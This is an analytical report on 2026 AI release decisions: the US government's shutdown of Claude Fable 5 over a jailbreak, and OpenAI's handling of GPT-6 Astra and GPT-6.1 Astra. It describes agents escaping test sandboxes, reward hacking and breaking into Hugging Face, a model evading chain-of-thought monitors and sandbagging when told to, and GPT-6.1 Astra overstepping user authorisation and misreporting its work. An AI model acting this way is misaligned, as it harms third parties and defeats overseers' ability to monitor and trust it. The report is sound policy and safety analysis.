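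Fable 5 passes risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that this would affect some legitimate scientific and security work. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, less than half the price of Mythos Preview but double that of Opus.

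The lower price suggests that Anthropic had made such a model cheaper to run, so the timing of the release fits the capacity explanation as well as the safety one. To prevent misuse, Anthropic had relied mainly on choosing trustworthy users for Glasswing, but with Fable 5 it had to rely on filters that anyone with an account could try to get around.

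## Claude Fable 5: a release stopped by the US government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night the US government had forced it offline. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's filters. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

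| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary government testing of the most capable models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 26 June | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to a few partners at the government's request |
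| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI ends the restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

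Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, and that the caller gave no details. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Trump had approved the decision, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

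A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the US government had helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks. If this is right, officials could have stopped the model before any customer had started to use it, when doing so would have caused the least disruption.

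### Why a rule about foreigners reached everyone

US export law can treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals. The letter covered everyone else, including a French engineer in California on a work visa and Anthropic's foreign staff.

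Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, but it could not use location to identify foreigners living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, so Anthropic may have no direct contact with the person asking. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

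Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). This might let it obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans, but only if it asks users for their nationality.

Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. In hindsight that looks too strong, because older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed on sale and Anthropic's run rate had grown by about half by the end of September. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own products had less protection, since the government gave them no notice and the law did not entitle them to any.

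### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

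Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the reaction was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Most of what outsiders know about the report comes from Anthropic or from Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to consult. In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic described only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws and did not mention the exploit code.

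The government has published much less. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic was judging the output Amazon had actually obtained, which other models could also produce, while the official was judging what the model could produce if its filters failed. The official feared that if a fairly simple prompt could get a minor answer past the filters, a cleverer one might get a much more harmful answer that only a Mythos-class model could produce. That fear was reasonable, but it was a prediction, and there was evidence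 against it. Testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and none had found one.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already lacked the relevant filters and was available only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable's filters made it no more dangerous. Concern about who those partners were is a better explanation. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export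 controls even before Fable 5 came out.

So the jailbreak may have been an opportunity to impose controls that part of the government already wanted. Lutnick's words when he lifted the controls also suggest this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the danger of a product reaching the wrong hands.

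Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the assessment, he cited CAISI, the department's centre for testing frontier models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the government had treated as inadequate, and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong".

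CAISI may have reached that view only after the shutdown. This is hard to check because officials had reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports on models (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The public has therefore learned CAISI's opinion of the safeguards from the company that built them.

### Amazon's part

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It supplies chips and data centres that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, sells access to those models through its cloud service, and was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. In June it also tested Fable 5 and informally advised the government.

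Amazon is unlikely to have been trying to sabotage Anthropic, because it stood to lose money if Anthropic failed. It had also notified Anthropic promptly, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

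In effect, the episode's most important outside safety finding reached the government because a chief executive happened to be on the phone. An independent researcher with the same result could have told Anthropic but probably could not have reached the Treasury secretary that day. And because the route was informal, nobody had to check the finding against an agreed standard before officials acted on it.

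### The safety margin

Fable 5's main filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets requests in this margin past the classifiers gives an attacker little of use.

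Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company treats the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak that produced only routine defensive work. That description may be a little generous, since Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous rather than probably harmless in its own explanation.

A filter with a wide margin blocks many harmless requests, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and that the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It will then block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it receives. Many of the people it turns away will be defenders and ordinary programmers.

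During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier satisfied the government. But blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier did little to reduce what an attacker could get from the company.

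### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
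| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might well score higher on the other two criteria, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple. The overall rating would then depend on how the four scores are combined, which the June proposal does not settle.

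Another problem with the first criterion is that it compares a jailbreak with tools already available, so the same exploit code will score lower as weaker models improve, even if it does just as much damage. Anthropic can fairly reply that blocking something people can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. But the competitor clauses in the companies' safety frameworks rest on the same reasoning, and in both cases one company's laxity could excuse another's.

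For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to take the model offline. The scale also does not specify when a government should step in, though officials who acted on a low-scoring jailbreak would at least have to explain why.

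### What the executive order said

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a cautious order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

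Under the order, agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to give it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This may be well before the public gets the model, though many reports described the access as a month's review before public release.

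The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The law firm Ropes & Gray observed that, because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The firm also expected that companies would come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme.

The best-known clause, section 3(c), provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that section 3 does not create such a power, not that the government has promised not to require permission to release a model. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, and adds that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. The Commerce Department could therefore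 demand a licence from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

Stopping the release did contradict the order's spirit. On the day of signing, the White House had announced that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would be overreach. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order's voluntary approach but warned that officials could use the NSA director's discretion against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic. When the government acted against Anthropic, it used a different power with fewer limits.

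### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One provision lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department had often used these "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to China. This letter's ban covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls its breadth unprecedented.

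It is harder to say whether someone who types a request and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt this, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. According to Mayer Brown, three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated the remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export rules, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

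The department's best reply would probably rely on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this, so access can leak some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to compiled programs, which are exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct their source code. It argues that if that possibility doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one.

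Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic and found the authority at least plausible on its face. He argued that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he was writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, then called the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with free-speech protections for published code.

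On balance, these lawyers' opinions go against the department, though none of them had seen its full argument. A customer with staff in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than sue. A court case might have taken months while rivals sold their newest models, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Even a doubtful legal power can be very effective against a company that can't wait for a court to rule on it.

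### What Anthropic conceded

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. Besides the stricter filter, it promised to:

- give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff to help test them and their safeguards
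- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and show them its reports on threats before publishing them
- set aside computing power and dedicated teams for joint research with the government
- help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this was not new, as Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It never conceded that the jailbreak was serious. Its larger concession was to accept continuing uncertainty, because the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

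### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden framework

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limit after previewing the model, and OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that declined a government request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step toward wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The restriction ended on 9 July.

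The result resembled the scheme in the executive order, in which the government gets early access, followed by a list of trusted partners, but that framework had not yet been set up. No law required OpenAI to wait. A person familiar with the Anthropic dispute had predicted to Axios that companies would not dare to defy the White House, and described the outcome as a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI may also have thought the delay sensible, since it lasted less than two weeks.

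The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but refused to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It briefed selected companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, and that companies that were not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden from the public.

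Most of what outsiders know comes from the executive order, which makes participation voluntary, has the NSA set the threshold and limits the early look to 30 days. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the White House would not disclose which companies the framework covers, how it evaluates models or who the trusted partners are. Some secrecy is defensible, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn which threats concern it. That is a poor reason to hide the list of partners, who gain a commercial advantage from early access. Critics in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) warn that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

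### Public authority or executive discretion?

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the shutdown, Dario Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

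The shutdown did poorly by that standard. The letter was secret until Bloomberg obtained it, and it did not explain the threat. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies a technology for control. They also asked what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

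The government can answer that an emergency power has to be quick. If Amazon had found a reliable way to make Fable 5 attack hospitals, few people would have wanted officials to wait for public comments. Anthropic had also turned down a request to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the officials involved were answerable to an elected president. This defence is fairly good for the first weekend but much weaker for the following two weeks, when the department could have published its reasons and set conditions for the model's return.

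The lack of stated reasons is more damaging because of the government's history with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His reaction doesn't show that politics caused the decision, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But that was only a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated the companies differently because of their models, Anthropic's earlier refusal or the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

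On this evidence, the recall was mostly a matter of executive discretion. Congress had given the department some power over exports, but a few officials decided that this power covered a chatbot, chose the company and privately settled the terms for lifting the ban. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on frontier releases. At the July hearing, he was asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not.

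## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one released, one held back

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Over the next eleven weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training, released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither model took part in the attack, but OpenAI made both release decisions under the scrutiny that followed.

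### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking challenges that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models can attack software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents reached the internet anyway on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

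Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about odd activity on their own network. By then, the agents had been getting onto the internet for eleven days. The staff connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

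Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

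OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using such a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, one day before agents got out again. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand what the message board meant, and the people with the power to stop the tests did not know everything staff had seen.

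### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, complicated forms of cheating became more common and the training rewarded them. The agents were also very persistent. The challenges included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have had no solution, and these made up 93 percent of the challenges that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted one another's goals. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but went ahead, while others declined to take part.

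Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found them, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already had them.

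The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response, and it could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model access for their experiments. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. Their report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but OpenAI is still the main source for what its managers knew and when.

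### Harm without a release

The research model that drove most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no rule about releases could have stopped the attack. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, one level below Critical, and it describes the research model as similar in scale. The test harmed Hugging Face, which did not know about it.

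A test of this kind has to be somewhat dangerous to be useful. OpenAI switched off its usual filters because a filtered model would have looked weaker than it was. But it could have monitored the agents without affecting the results. A model writes out its reasoning as it works, which is called its chain of thought. OpenAI already used monitors that read this reasoning on most of its internal coding work and many training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

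### The first training pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not quantify them. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

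OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The monitors add roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models they watch. If a monitor raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the activity. This rule is more useful than a general promise of caution because the person on call knows what to do when the evidence is unclear.

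OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's decision is weak evidence against the view that no company will slow down alone, because the pause was short and covered only some of its work, and customers could keep using the models they already had.

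### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, while it was still responding to the attack, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help.
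- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

Under the framework's rule for development, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. The pause restricted staff before any customer had the model.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

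A model rated Critical can still be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argued that the safeguards met this standard. It considered two dangers: that criminals might use the model for attacks, and that the model might do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

To show that it had limited misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provided further protection. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later.

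To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra while customers used it and to stop tasks that looked unauthorised.

These safeguards had a commercial drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model continued, while tasks that developers ran through their own software would stop.

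### Was the risk low enough?

Most of OpenAI's published evidence shows that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is useful, but under the framework, the question is whether the remaining risk is low enough. A more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so it could behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. About one in twelve jailbreak requests got past the model's own refusals. To judge the remaining risk, outsiders would need to know how many of those also got past the other safeguards.

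The decoy test is limited for a different reason, which is that it closely resembled a failure OpenAI had just spent weeks studying. It shows that OpenAI had probably dealt with that failure, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI itself expects that future incidents may look different.

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a more serious problem. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had been instructed to do this, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But monitoring was supposed to catch the cases in which a model did misbehave, and it had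 become less reliable for Astra, where it was most needed.

The trade site Forkast reports that two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed deep concern about this. Monitors that checked only the model's actions worked better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which partly offsets the loss. Apollo Research also found that when the model reasoned at length, 41.1 percent of samples showed signs that it recognised it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, so this finding is a reason to trust the good results a little less, although it does not show that Astra behaved this way.

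I think OpenAI made a respectable but not conclusive case for a restricted release. It had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, though the definition of Critical stayed the same between 7 August and 1 September.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declining to name a release date. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, so competition did not override every concern, but it would have made a longer delay expensive.

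### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but the reports do not identify who made the final decision.

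GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within what the user had authorised and at being honest about its work. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, says that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. Each fault makes the other worse, because users can correct a model that goes too far only if they find out about it.

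GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, a failing OpenAI calls "laziness". Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. For example, an agent asked to repair a database might find that it lacks the password. A lazy agent would stop there, while an overeager one would look for a password in someone else's files. Customers will pay for an agent that gets past obstacles without help, but the same persistence helped cause the attack on Hugging Face.

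The trade-off is real but explains only part of the problem. The agent in the example could ask for the password, and OpenAI had said in August that it was training models to ask for clarification or stop safely. Asking or stopping also has a drawback, since people buy such agents partly so that they can leave them alone. It is harder to see why persistence should lead an agent to give a false account of what it did. Training that rewards a model for appearing to finish a task could produce both faults, but in that case the remedy is to improve the training rather than accept less honesty in return for more effort.

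### What it cost to say no

OpenAI made the announcement one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. A new flagship would have been an obvious attraction, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for software developers, but OpenAI had other products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. On the day of the conference, OpenAI (2026) added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol that autumn, so it did not have to abandon the whole 6.1 generation.

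Public scrutiny also made it easier to hold the model back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had accessed the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that AI executives were about to meet President Trump. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within its limits would have been hard to defend that week. If the model had then caused an incident, OpenAI's test results would have shown that the company knew about the fault.

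Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably still lost OpenAI some sales to two rival models. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper and scored higher on a widely used index of overall ability, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI had no new flagship until it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than if it had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

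PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) relays the Journal's view that major AI companies rarely call off a release over safety. OpenAI deserves credit for calling one off, but giving up a model is easier when a company has a recent one to sell and expects a better one within weeks.

### Comparing the two decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reached the company's highest published level of danger, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on two tests of behaviour. These decisions can be consistent, because OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra relied partly on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI had called it its "most aligned" model so far, meaning the one that best did what people intended. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing long tasks alone and less likely to stay within its limits. If it was also at least as capable at hacking, OpenAI could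 not have made the same case for releasing it.

OpenAI has published its Critical threshold, so outsiders can argue about whether a model has crossed it. It gave no comparable definition of the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Jain gave the direction of the changes but no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new model was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra or worse than even GPT-5.6 Sol. A flexible standard lets staff act on problems that nobody foresaw, but it also lets the company relax the standard next time without outsiders noticing.

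The choice of test also affects which model looks safer. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes this finding. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI's decoy test, also run without those filters, had shown the opposite. Both results can be right, since a model may avoid one kind of unauthorised attack and attempt another. But by the institute's test, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, had got worse in much the same way as GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back.

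Withholding GPT-6 Astra would have cost OpenAI much more than withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because it would have had only GPT-5.6 Sol to compete with its rivals' new models. Releasing the first and withholding the second therefore suited OpenAI commercially, but its own tests also supported both decisions, so this does not prove that money decided either case. A harder test would be a flagship that did badly on safety when OpenAI had no other recent model to sell.

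### Training resumes and GPT-6.2 follows

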